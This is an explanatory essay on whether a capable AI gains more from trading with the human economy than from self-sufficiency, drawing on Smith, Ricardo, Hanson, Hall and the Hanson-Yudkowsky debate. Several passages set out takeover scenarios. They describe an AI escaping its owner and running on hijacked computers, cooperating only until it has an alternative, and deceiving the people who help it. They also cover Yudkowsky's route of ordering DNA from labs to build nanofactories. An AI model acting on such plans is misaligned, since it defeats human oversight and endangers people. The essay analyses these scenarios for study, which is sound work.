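# Whether AI systems gain more from the existing technological system than from acting alone, and whether that gives them reason to cooperate with people

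## What the argument claims and the economics it uses

Researchers who study advanced AI disagree about whether a very capable AI system would gain more by working with human society or apart from it. Human capability depends on a worldwide technological system of tools, infrastructure, firms, institutions and know-how. No single person could rebuild that system, and some writers argue that much the same is true of an AI. They argue that it would become more capable by trading with the system and building on it than by developing alone, and so would have reason to cooperate with the people who run it. Others reply that this reason lasts only while the AI needs people.

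Suppose an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, software or other people's services) has a long task that it would do better on better computer chips. It could design the chips and build a factory to make them, or it could earn money at something it already does well and buy them. Economists use the word autarky for producing everything one needs without trade, and autarky in chips would be a very large undertaking.

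The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) counted more than 1,000 steps in making a chip, which crosses borders 70 times before it reaches a customer. Production takes around 300 inputs, such as ultra-pure silicon wafers and gases, and more than 50 classes of high-tech equipment. One factory for advanced chips costs about $20 billion, and a large chip firm may rely on as many as 16,000 suppliers. Hillrichs and Wölfl (2025), in *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, identified nine core countries. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* describes firms that are the world's only source of their technology at a given level of performance. An AI that refused to buy from such a firm would have to work out the firm's methods for itself.

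Two projects from 2026 show how companies with both money and AI choose between working alone and using existing suppliers. OpenAI and the chip firm Broadcom designed a chip, Jalapeño, for running trained language models. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, the chip went from design to production in nine months, and the company's own models sped up the work. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the help it describes was in the design. According to *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* (2026), a Reuters report published by TechCentral, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the chip, Celestica of Canada builds the servers, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea supply Broadcom with memory chips.

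Elon Musk wants to go much further towards making everything himself. His planned Terafab in Austin would put logic chips, memory, packaging, testing and the production of lithography masks (the stencils for the circuit pattern) into a single building. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* (2026) put the price at $20 billion in March, and Yu (2026), in *Inside Terafab*, put it at $16.8 billion in August. But Musk said that his companies would go on buying from TSMC, Samsung and Micron. Terafab would also need machines from ASML, the Dutch firm whose equipment prints the finest circuits onto silicon. Jacobs (2026), in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, cites an analyst who expects a new customer to wait a couple of years for one. People run both projects, with AI as a tool at most, so the projects are evidence of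 how hard it is to make chips alone, but not much evidence of what an AI would choose.

### The division of labour

Buying often beats making, generally because of the division of labour. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small pin factory where ten men divided up about eighteen operations, such as drawing, straightening, cutting and pointing the wire. Together they made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that if they had worked separately and without training in the trade, none of them could have made twenty pins a day, and perhaps not even one.

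Smith traced the gain from dividing labor to three causes. A worker who does one thing all day gets very good at it and loses no time moving between jobs, and people who attend to a single operation tend to invent machines for it. These causes don't apply equally to an AI. Software loses little time in changing tasks, and a skill that one copy of a program acquires can pass to every other copy. But the machines already exist in very large numbers, and people own them, so an AI would have to either use them or build its own.

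No single worker in the pin factory could match its output, but any of them could presumably have learned all eighteen operations. For most modern goods, no one could learn every operation involved. In *I, Pencil*, an essay written in the voice of a pencil, Read (1958) claimed that nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil. The pencil's cedar comes from California and Oregon, its graphite from Ceylon and its clay from Mississippi, and its eraser needs rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies. Somebody also has to make the saws, the ships and the loggers' coffee. Read counted millions of contributors, including the pencil company's president, each with a tiny share of the know-how. Much of this kind of know-how is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and an AI could not learn that part just by reading.

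The same goes for laptops. As Sotala points out in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, no one could build a laptop alone, yet manufacturers, online stores and delivery companies let almost anyone get one with very little effort. What people can do with this system is therefore a poor guide to what they could do without it. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) credits the worldwide division of labour with making humans rich. Parts of goods are now shipped across the world, at a transport cost that looks extravagant, because the benefits of letting each place specialise are so much larger.

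### Three claims that often travel together

The argument from these facts to the conclusion that a powerful AI would leave people in peace relies on three separate claims.

The capability claim is that an AI becomes more capable by using the existing system than by working alone. The examples of pins, pencils and chip factories all bear on this claim, but it also assumes that the AI could not reproduce the relevant parts of the system quickly and with few resources. Facts about human workers cannot establish that assumption.

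The cooperation claim is that an AI therefore has reason to cooperate with the people who run the system. In Sotala's summary, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that AIs would need the capability of human society before they could wipe it out, and that the easiest way to get that capability would be to collaborate with society and use its resources peacefully. The capability claim supports using society's resources, but it doesn't show that an AI would do so peacefully. A burglar also depends on the wider economy and would be much worse off without it. For an AI to have reason to cooperate, honest dealing would have to bring it more than theft, fraud or force would, after counting the risks of each.

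The protection claim is that people are therefore safe from an AI whose goals differ from theirs. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Better chips would be an instrumental goal for almost any AI, whatever its final goal. A misaligned AI is one whose final goals differ from those its makers or users intended.

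Misalignment alone does not rule out trade. In his introduction to Read's essay, Milton Friedman remarked that the people who make a pencil live in many lands and may even hate one another, yet they cooperate because each wants what they can get by trading. An AI that cared nothing for people could in principle cooperate with them for the same reason. For people to be safe, though, the AI's reason to cooperate would have to last, cover people whose work it has no use for, and outweigh whatever it could get by turning on them. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala's post, expected an AI to cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative. The extreme case is what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow without humans. Thompson (2025) finds that a misaligned superintelligence would hold back from full predation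 under "surprisingly weak conditions", but those conditions include rival AIs to which people can flee.

How long AI systems have this reason to cooperate depends partly on how fast AI develops. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own design, and the improved version can make further improvements. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. It may be fast or slow, and it may happen in one system or across many. If one system had a fast takeoff, it would need to trade for only a short time.

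### Comparative advantage

One objection to the cooperation claim is that an AI better than people at everything would have nothing to buy from them. The standard answer, the theory of comparative advantage, is correct but limited.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 50 repairs in a day, while a person can produce 1 design or carry out 5 repairs. The AI is a hundred times faster at designs and ten times faster at repairs. But in the time a repair takes, the AI could produce 2 designs, while the person could produce only a fifth of one. The design work each party gives up to make a repair is the opportunity cost of that repair. The party with the lower opportunity cost has the comparative advantage, so the person has the comparative advantage in repairs.

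Suppose the AI trades the person one design for one repair. The AI gives up 1 design for a repair that would have taken it as long as 2 designs. The person receives a whole design for a repair that took the time of 0.2 designs. The table below shows what each has at the end of a day if they make this trade twice and each does only the job in which it has the comparative advantage. The rows for working alone keep the number of repairs the same, so the whole gain appears in the designs.

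| | Repairs | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI, working alone | 2 | 96 |
| AI, trading | 2 | 98 |
| Person, working alone | 3 | 0.4 |
| Person, trading | 3 | 2 |

The one-for-one rate is only an example. At a price of *p* designs per repair, the AI gains 2 − *p* designs on every repair it buys and the person gains *p* − 0.2. Any price between 0.2 and 2 therefore leaves both better off, though at 0.21 the person gains only a hundredth of a design per repair. The two gains always add up to 1.8 designs, but the theory doesn't fix the price within that range, so it doesn't determine how the AI and the person divide that total. An Econlib essay on AI and comparative advantage makes the same point.

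The AI's gain can also become very small compared with its total output. A person who does repairs all day saves the AI a tenth of a day's work, before subtracting what the AI gives in return. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, it still gives up 2 designs for each repair it does, so the exchange still benefits it in theory. But the person's whole day now saves it only a hundredth of a day. Explaining the job and waiting for the result could easily outweigh that saving.

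If instead the AI improves only at repairs, the gain from trade shrinks for a different reason. At 500 repairs a day, the AI gives up 0.2 designs for each repair, the same as the person, so neither gains by trading. At 1,000 repairs a day, the person has the comparative advantage in designs and should make those, at the rate of one a day. People nearly always have a comparative advantage in something, but it may not be worth much.

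The theory's best-known example comes from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his figures, a unit of cloth takes the labour of 100 men for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, and a unit of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal needs less labour for both, but it still does well to make wine and import cloth, because making a unit of cloth itself would mean giving up 1.125 units of wine (90 divided by 80), while England gives up only about 0.83 (100 divided by 120).

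Ricardo assumed that capital and labour stay in their own countries, a condition that matters more for AI than it did for Portugal. If they could move freely, he wrote, it would be best to make both wine and cloth in Portugal and to move England's cloth-making capital and labour there. He thought this would mostly not happen, because owners feared for capital outside their control and people were reluctant to leave home. For an AI, the counterpart of English capital is the land, electricity and machinery that people now use. An AI that could acquire these might produce more by using them itself than by trading with the people who had them.

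The result also assumes that exchange is voluntary, so either party can refuse and work alone with what it has, and that property is secure. In the example, the AI gives the person one design for each repair. If it could force the person to do the repair for nothing, it would gain 2 designs each time instead of 1. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that nobody needs to trade with a party they can force. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but that it gives no extra protection to people who lack them.

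The last assumption is that both parties go on existing. The theory compares trading with leaving each other alone, and in both cases the person survives and keeps their workshop and electricity supply. It does not consider the case where the AI system gets rid of the person and uses the workshop for something else.

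## The case for trade over self-sufficiency, 1999 to 2009

Two writers applied the economics of specialisation to AI long before AI systems could do much paid work. Robin Hanson argued that people who think about the future expect too much self-sufficiency of every kind, including in AI. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, then worked out how fast a single AI could improve itself if it refused to trade, and concluded that it would hardly improve at all.

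### Hanson's six dreams

Hanson wrote "Dreams of Autarky" in 1999 and revised it in 2001. He addressed it to people who, like him, expected enormous technological change within a century. Most knowledgeable people did not, and Hanson's side tended to attribute the disagreement to the doubters' biases. He thought his side should look hard for its own biases, and he suggested that one was a habit of imagining machines and communities that depend on the rest of the world far less than anything does now.

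He gave six examples:

- colonies in space
- "genie" nanotechnology, meaning a small factory that can make almost anything
- AI that can pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test)
- a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly outgrows everyone else
- digital credentials that keep a person's various dealings separate from one another
- private law, where any two people can choose the legal rules between them

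The clearest case is a space colony, which would have to make nearly everything itself because moving material to and from orbit costs far more than moving it around on Earth. It could exchange plenty of data but import only a tiny fraction of its physical supplies. Hanson pointed out that a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet almost nobody wanted one.

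In his nanotechnology example, Hanson roughly estimated how far a breakthrough would fall short of self-sufficiency. Manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP when he wrote, and the physical capital used in manufacturing for about 5%. Control over individual atoms promised to make that capital cheap. But a refrigerator-sized factory that made all ordinary consumer goods would also have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors without help, which Hanson said required AI far more advanced than any that then existed. This is a good argument against expecting such factories soon, but a much weaker one about a world with very advanced AI, which would already have the AI these factories need.

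Hanson's forecast about AI itself has not held up well. Software in 1999 came mostly in specialised modules that were easy to copy but hard to adapt, while people supplied the general knowledge. He suspected that software would collectively become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass the Turing test. A large language model is a single piece of software with very broad knowledge, and that generality is largely why companies sell it. But those companies still depend on others, because they train their models on text written by a great many people and run them on chips from a worldwide supply chain.

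The local singularity matters most for the question of AI and trade. Hanson thought another large acceleration in growth was possible. By his figures, the world economy had recently doubled about every fifteen years, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand years before agriculture. But he doubted that the next acceleration would happen in one place. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. And when regions were isolated from each other, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

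Hanson argued that one group could outgrow the world only with an unusual technology that met two conditions. Progress in the technology would have to depend only on advances within it, which a small group could keep producing at will, and that progress alone would have to be enough to take over the world. He knew of no such technology. One candidate people had imagined was a computer program that learned to improve itself, and most of the later argument is about whether AI meets his two conditions.

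The digital credentials and private law examples add little here because they concern whether one human relationship can be independent of another, which is a different problem from an AI's lack of a chip factory. If the examples fail, they fail because employers ask questions and people care which laws cover the strangers they meet.

Hanson's explanation for the bias is evolutionary. Living cells make most of what they need, and for most of human history a tribe of a few tens of people did too. Dependence on distant strangers is only a few centuries or millennia old, and he thought human minds had not adapted to it. He cited as signs that people readily restrict trade between nations and that writers tend to put their utopias on islands or in isolated valleys. This is plausible, but he offered no test of it, and explaining why people might believe something on poor evidence doesn't show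 that it is false. The essay's economic history is better evidence.

Hanson conceded that high levels of autarky are physically possible, so the question is whether people will think the benefits worth the costs. Small isolated groups are getting more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and those that trade remain far ahead. The answer therefore depends on who is choosing and what they care about. Governments often pay extra to make weapons at home because a foreign supplier might cut them off. An AI that expected people to interfere with its goals could have a similar reason to choose self-sufficiency, despite its being slower and more expensive, even if Hanson is right that trade is more productive.

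### A community of scientists

Hanson did not estimate how much an isolated AI would lose. Hall came to that question by asking whether a machine can improve itself without limit.

Many AI researchers doubted that an AI could improve itself without limit. They called the idea the bootstrap fallacy and cited decades of failed programs. Two of the best known, AM and Eurisko, came closest to open-ended learning but then stopped making progress. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviewed the arguments on both sides. Against unlimited improvement, he listed the fixed ceilings on what animals can learn, the record of failed programs, and the fact that any learner needs built-in assumptions, which speed up its learning but narrow what it can learn. His arguments in favour included the success of evolution, which began with single cells and progressed well beyond them.

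The argument Hall found most compelling compares a single scientist with the scientific community. A scientist has limited memory, ages and dies, and may spend a whole career attached to a wrong idea. The community has no apparent limits of this kind. Its members start from different assumptions, and eventually someone starts from ones that fit. Hall reasoned that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can build one that does what the scientific community does, and so unlimited improvement is possible.

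The same reasoning gave him reason to expect a slow takeoff. He suspected that the average human mind falls just short of what unlimited improvement requires, since only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. Human-level AIs would therefore have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before they could improve themselves without limit.

This supports part of the capability claim, because a lone mind does worse than a community. But the argument doesn't require the community to include people. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. It would read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. The owner of one such machine could presumably use it to run a thousand minds at ordinary speed instead,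 enough to staff a fair-sized research institute.

Hall also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, and he used this prediction to explain why people need not fear a sudden takeoff. But by 2026, AI agents were writing software and doing research in the laboratories that built them.

### The AI as accountant

Hall presented his economic model in *Singularity, part 3*, an essay the Foresight Institute published in February 2009. He said the analysis came from a paper he gave at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. That paper is presumably "Engineering Utopia", which dblp's bibliography of the proceedings, *AGI 2008*, lists among the workshop papers.

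The model treats self-improvement as an investment. Anyone with an income can spend it all on living or invest some of it in becoming better at earning, and the share reinvested helps set the rate of growth. Hall first estimated how much human society reinvests in improving AI. About 1% of the US population were scientists or engineers, and he assumed that about 1% of those, or some 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He thought perhaps ten times as many were improving computer hardware and software in general.

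Hall reasoned that an AI has to pay for power, space and equipment like any other business, so the most it can reinvest over the long run is its profit margin. He put this at 10%, a thousand times the share that society was then putting into AI research.

Hall then assumed that the 30,000 researchers improve AI at the rate of Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power at a given price to grow exponentially, so each researcher contributes 0.00002 a year. He didn't show the division, but a rate of 0.6 a year divided by 30,000 would give this figure. A new AI with the ability of one human researcher would therefore improve by 0.002% a year if it spent all its time improving itself.

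An AI could do far better by getting a job than by working alone. Hall's example is an AI that works as an accountant and spends its salary on new hardware every year. If computers at a given price improve by 60% a year, the same money buys about ten times the computing power after five years. Five years of solitary research would make the AI about 0.01% better.

The gap is so wide because buyers share the cost of research. When thousands of engineers improve a chip, the improvement goes into every chip of that design, and each customer pays a tiny part of the engineers' wages, whereas an AI that does research only for itself bears the entire cost.

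Hall also applied comparative advantage to an AI's own upgrades, arguing that an AI that is good at designing hardware should design it for the market and buy its software improvements with the proceeds.

Hall claimed that his conclusion hardly depends on his estimates and would hold even if the AI reinvested everything and the field needed only 1% as many researchers. The table below redoes the arithmetic with 0.6 a year as the market's rate of improvement. The percentages are a reconstruction, not Hall's own.

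| Case | Researchers in the field | Share the AI reinvests | Yearly gain working alone | Yearly gain of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's estimates | 30,000 | 10% | 0.0002% | 60% |
| AI reinvests everything | 30,000 | 100% | 0.002% | 60% |
| AI reinvests everything, small field | 300 | 100% | 0.2% | 60% |

Even in the last row, the market improves 300 times as fast as the lone AI. This ratio does not depend on the exact speed of Moore's law. If *N* researchers improve the technology at a rate *g* a year, and an AI working alone matches one researcher and reinvests a share *s*, then it improves at a rate of *sg*/*N* a year. Dividing that by the market's rate, *g*, leaves *s*/*N*.

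The claim of robustness is correct for the numbers that Hall varied, but he kept the AI equal to one researcher throughout. Working alone, an AI equal to *k* researchers would improve *k* times as fast, and it would match the market once *k* reached *N*/*s*. That threshold is 300,000 on his estimates and 300 in the last row of the table. All the AI systems a large company runs could plausibly do the work of 300 researchers.

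Hall considered one reason to set the figure higher. People often suppose that an AI, being software, would be especially good at rewriting software. Hall replied that programmers soon turn any advance in automatic programming into tools that everyone can use. If the gains were easy, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their work. He thought the hardest part of programming is deciding what the program should do, which takes the whole range of human abilities. He therefore found stories of an overnight takeoff circular, because they assume that the AI has superhuman ability at the start.

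The reply was reasonable in 2009, when such assistants did not exist. Programmers have since bought them, much as Hall expected, but their arrival removes his evidence that the gains are hard to reach. A reader named JamesG, commenting below the Foresight Institute essay, made the simpler objection that a computer with the same processing power as a brain would still have far better memory and arithmetic, so one human equivalent is the wrong place to start.

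### Why the break-even point moves

Hall acknowledged that an AI would stop benefiting from trade if it grew large enough to match Moore's law on its own. If it started with the ability of one researcher and grew by 60% a year by buying better hardware, it would take about 22 years to match a field that stayed at 30,000 researchers, or about 27 years if it could devote only a tenth of its effort to research.

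Hall argued that the field would improve as fast as the AI. Once a human-level AI costs less than a human worker, companies will employ more and more AIs, and the number of minds working on AI and computer hardware will grow at the rate of Moore's law. After ten years the AI would be about 110 times as capable as when it began, but so would the field, and the AI would still be only one part in 30,000 of it. Hall compared this to buying chips from Intel. You may get better at building chips, but Intel gets better too, so it still makes sense to buy from Intel.

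The argument works for an AI that grows at the same rate as the market. A successful business grows faster than its market, sometimes for many years, and an AI that put its profits into more computers, as well as newer ones, might do the same. If it doubled its size relative to the field every year, it would catch up in 15 years, since 2 to the 15th power is 32,768. Hall should therefore have written "for as long as no single AI outgrows the field" instead of "always".

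The break-even point moves further away because companies use more and more AIs in the field. After some years, machines do most of the work of improving chips and software, while people own the firms but do little of the research. The lone AI still has strong reason to buy from that market, but its reason to deal with people then depends on what they still do in the market, or on whether the law still recognises them as the owners. This is a narrower basis for the cooperation claim than the examples of the pencil and the pin factory seemed to offer.

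### Thirty thousand copies

Hall then worked through a case he called fanciful. Thirty thousand cognitive scientists create an AI that can do their research, make 30,000 copies of it, and resign. The money for their salaries is used to rent commercial servers for the copies. On the first day, the copies do exactly as much research as the scientists did.

After that, the copies become more effective because computing gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, so the same salaries buy more of it. The copies also improve their own programs. Hall assumed that software advances about as fast as hardware, which doubles the total rate of improvement, and he concluded that the 30,000 human equivalents would become about 5 billion in a decade.

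That figure follows if hardware and software each grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.6 a year. The total rate is then 1.2, and over ten years the community grows by a factor of e^12, or about 163,000. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 4.9 billion. The same rate explains Hall's remark that after two years each human equivalent of processing power would be doing 11 times as much programming as a person, since e^2.4 is about 11. At this rate the community grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, an increase of roughly 230%, though Hall described it as approximately 300%.

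Small differences in the rate have a large effect over ten years. The next table, also a reconstruction, shows the result for three readings of Moore's law. The last is the pace Hall used in his 2007 paper.

| Hardware improvement | Combined growth factor per year | Human equivalents after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% more each year | 2.6 | 360 million |
| 0.6 a year, compounded continuously | 3.3 | 4.9 billion |
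| A thousandfold each decade | 4.0 | 30 billion |

Hall claimed that his growth rate was an upper bound on self-improvement under current conditions, and he expected the real rate to be lower. Growth in most technologies follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. Memory and communications improve at different rates from processors, so the slowest part limits the whole system. Hall also did not expect a whole profession to resign and hand over its pay.

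But the calculation leaves out an effect that would speed up the copies' growth. Hall took the lone AI's progress to be proportional to the number of researchers. If the same rule applied to the copies, 60,000 human equivalents would improve their software twice as fast as 30,000 did, and 120,000 four times as fast, so growth would keep accelerating. If hardware went on improving at its usual 0.6 a year, the formula would give an infinite number of human equivalents after about 14 months.

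Nothing real does that, so research must get harder as it advances. For growth to stay at the steady rate in Hall's example, research would have to get harder exactly as fast as the community grew. Each human equivalent would then add about 1/163,000 as much to the rate of progress at the end of the decade as at the start. Hall gave no reason to expect such an exact match, and without it his figure describes one possible path, not an upper bound.

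Research does get harder. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman says that each doubling of computer performance takes more work than the one before, and that physical limits must eventually stop the process. He considers how much harder it gets an open question, which he had earlier tried to answer with data from Intel and other large chip makers. The case of the 30,000 copies depends almost entirely on the answer. The case of the lone accountant doesn't, because one researcher's worth of effort is tiny either way.

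The copies also come close to the size at which Hall thought trade would stop being worthwhile. They equal the whole field of AI research on the first day. On his growth curve, they outnumber the roughly 300,000 people he thought were improving computer hardware and software before the end of the second year. But they could do all their own research long before they could produce all their own goods, because they would still be renting servers and somebody would still have to make the chips. Designing a better chip factory is research, but running one takes machines, materials and a good deal of tacit knowledge.

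### Where the model could fail

Hall compared an AI that buys improvements with one that makes them all itself, but a company can do both. It can buy the best chips on the market, use its own AI to improve its software, and keep the results secret. Suppose the market improves by 60% a year and a laboratory's private research adds another 6 percentage points, which on Hall's figures takes 3,000 researchers or their equivalent in AI. After ten years the laboratory is about 44% ahead of everyone who only buys improvements. That lead isn't enough to take over the world, but it keeps growing, and does so faster as the laboratory adds more AI researchers.

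The model also holds only if the improvements are for sale. Chip makers sell to almost anyone who can pay because they have no better use for the chips. The owner of a much better AI might earn more by using it than by selling it, in which case other AIs could not reach its level by buying improvements. Hall thought advances in programming would reach the market quickly, but he may have been generalising from software tools, which companies had mostly sold or given away.

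Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated self-improvement with Hanson in 2008, commented on Hall's essay. He thought the disagreement was mainly about which kinds of improvement are "strongly recursive", meaning roughly that a gain in ability improves the process that produces further gains. A salary that buys new hardware each year does this only weakly. The 30,000 copies do it much more, and Hall's arithmetic treats the two cases differently without explaining why.

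Hall's accountant also earns its salary and pays its bills. An AI that somebody owns would not normally keep its wages, so the owner would decide whether to reinvest them. An AI that had escaped its owner's control might not pay for things at all. Hall mentioned this possibility in a single sentence, where he doubted that an AI running on hijacked computers could put more than 10% of its resources into basic research. That limits how fast the AI could improve itself through its own research, but it could still spend stolen money on chips from Intel, which by Hall's own reasoning is the better plan.

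Hall relied on supervision, not trade, to keep AIs honest. In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall (2006) wrote that runaway AI would quite possibly be the first of the big technological dangers to arrive. He expected companies to build the first strong AIs and to program them to compete first and worry about ethics later, if at all. He also thought that a system able to modify itself had a good chance of evading any rules its makers gave it. He therefore wanted institutions that answer to the public to watch such AIs constantly. He argued that under constant watch, being moral is easier than pretending to be, because pretending takes effort and may fail.

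*Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (Hall 2006) described the singularity as the point where greater intelligences control so much of life that people can't predict what happens next. A year later Hall saw several reasons not to be alarmed, all of which suggest a slow start: human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, its software would be full of bugs for years, and it would take time to train.

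They give no assurance about a community that has already started to grow. If supervision keeps AIs honest, the supervisors have to keep pace with them. After ten years on the growth curve in Hall's 2009 essay, there would be about 163,000 human equivalents for each scientist who resigned. People could not watch that many by themselves, so they would have to rely on other AIs to do most of the watching. Those AIs would need to be trustworthy for some reason other than human supervision.

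## The reply that a powerful AI would build its own means, 2008 to 2014

In Hall's model, an AI keeps buying chips because the market improves them faster than the AI could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a sufficiently capable AI to find the same market a bottleneck. It would use people and their factories to get started, and then build faster ones of its own. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the blog posts in which the two men argued about this in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.)

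### From UberTool to the nanofactory

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large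 community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that stop the winner of a technological race from getting far ahead. When firms need inputs from each other, one firm's success benefits its suppliers too. Leaks let rivals copy the leader, and shared standards make the leaks easier to use. Hanson thought this was the main reason the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly than those from the first successful form of life, which seems to have wiped out all others.

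Yudkowsky replied in a November 2008 post, *Total Nano Domination*. He agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, because someone who writes better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and cannot improve either while others make them. Suppose a group spends 60 on its own work and 40 on chips and power. If it becomes ten times as efficient at its own work, its total costs fall from 100 to 46, but they cannot fall below 40 unless its suppliers improve. By then nearly all its spending goes on things it buys, so it has much more to gain than before from learning to make them itself.

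Hall had thought the same dependence was good for the buyer, who gets other people's research for almost nothing. Either view could be right in a given case, depending on whether the suppliers are improving their goods faster than the buyer could.

Yudkowsky's example of a group that could do without its suppliers was one with advanced nanotechnology. A nanofactory, which builds things from individual atoms, could find raw materials almost anywhere, make its own solar cells and make copies of itself. Yudkowsky described such a factory as containing its own supply chain. He guessed that nobody could have conquered the world of 1950 with a single modern computer, because the computing industry depends on chip factories, but that somebody with a nanofactory and a library of designs might have.

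He conceded to Hanson that such a factory might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. He also accepted that rival countries would be close behind and would still have nuclear weapons, and that designing and debugging products would remain hard even if making them became easy. So he could believe in a gradual path to nanotechnology on which no country or company ever jumped ahead. But he thought races would become less stable along the way. Today, a laboratory that makes a chip run 50% faster needs a new factory before the advance matters much. If rivals could rebuild their equipment at once, the same result might cause an international crisis within minutes.

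A comment under the post, apparently Hanson's, said that a sudden takeover would require a team to make everything on site without losing much efficiency, double its capacity in much less than a day, and soon have more capacity than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of computing mattered more than the amount of manufacturing, and that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity might be enough. That would require a smaller factory, but someone would still have to make the first cubic metre of nanocomputers. The next chapter in the collected debate is Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky", in which he questions this kind of self-contained factory. Hanson's argument seems stronger for any technology that exists, since nobody has built anything like a general nanofactory.

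They also disagreed about whether AIs would share their improvements. In a comment on his own post, Yudkowsky said he expected differences in design to make trade between AIs harder than trade between nanotechnology projects. Hanson had argued that shared standards tend to spread. Hanson's view has held up better so far, since most leading AI systems of the 2020s use variants of one design, the transformer, and developers borrow heavily from each other's published methods.

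Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs traded improvements among themselves, people could not install those improvements in their own brains. A group of misaligned AIs might therefore advance together, agree on how to divide the gains, and use up the living world without caring about anyone in it. Here Yudkowsky grants the capability claim and Hanson's point about sharing but denies the protection claim.

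### The argument from speed

*Total Nano Domination* also considers uploads, which are human brains copied into software. Yudkowsky supposed that the first working uploads on nanocomputers might think ten thousand times as fast as a person, which would give them about a year of thought every hour. A research team of uploads with a one-day lead could make itself ten times faster in the first hour and ten times faster again in the second. Yudkowsky did not think this would happen, because he expected somebody to build a misaligned AI on such hardware first.

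Human infrastructure is very slow for an AI that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person. A three-day laboratory order takes the equivalent of about 82 years of human thinking time, and a two-year wait for a lithography machine takes 20,000 years.

In a book chapter on AI and global risk, also from 2008, Yudkowsky suggested how a fast mind might get around this problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives a shorter version. In this scenario, the AI buys or steals time on existing computers. Once it can predict how proteins fold, it emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins they make to build molecular factories, which then make faster processors and other equipment.

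Every early step uses the existing system, since the AI needs other people's computers, a commercial laboratory and a delivery service. On the argument from speed, the capability claim is therefore true at first but not for long. Mayer, in *Johannes C. Mayer comments on Being at peace with Doom*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the easiest way to begin is to get humans to do things, and that after the nanofactories exist, "you don't need the humans anymore". If so, the cooperation claim holds only for that first period, and even then the AI might deceive the people who help it.

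Fast thinking doesn't speed up everything, though. A commenter on the post asked how much research time goes to thinking and how much to simulations and physical experiments, and whether fast uploads would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If half of a project's time goes to physical work, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total. An AI could try to redesign the physical work, but it would have to test the new design at the old speed.

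The 82-year figure can also mislead because an AI waiting for a delivery could pause itself or work on something else, and the order would still arrive in three days. The delay matters only as much as it sets back the AI's goals. It sets them back a lot if a rival AI is also running fast, or if people are about to find out what the AI is doing. Otherwise, speed gives an AI a reason to replace human infrastructure only if it can find something better, and the original question was whether it can.

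In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system built by DeepMind, predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, but molecular factories did not follow. This was only a partial test of the route through proteins, because Yudkowsky's scenario assumed an AI that was also good at inventing new molecular machines, which is harder than predicting the shapes of proteins. Still, the absence of such factories suggests that there are more slow steps than the short version of the story mentions.

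### How much of civilisation one mind has to match

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares an AI's self-improvement to a chain reaction in uranium. In the chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For an AI, *k* would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

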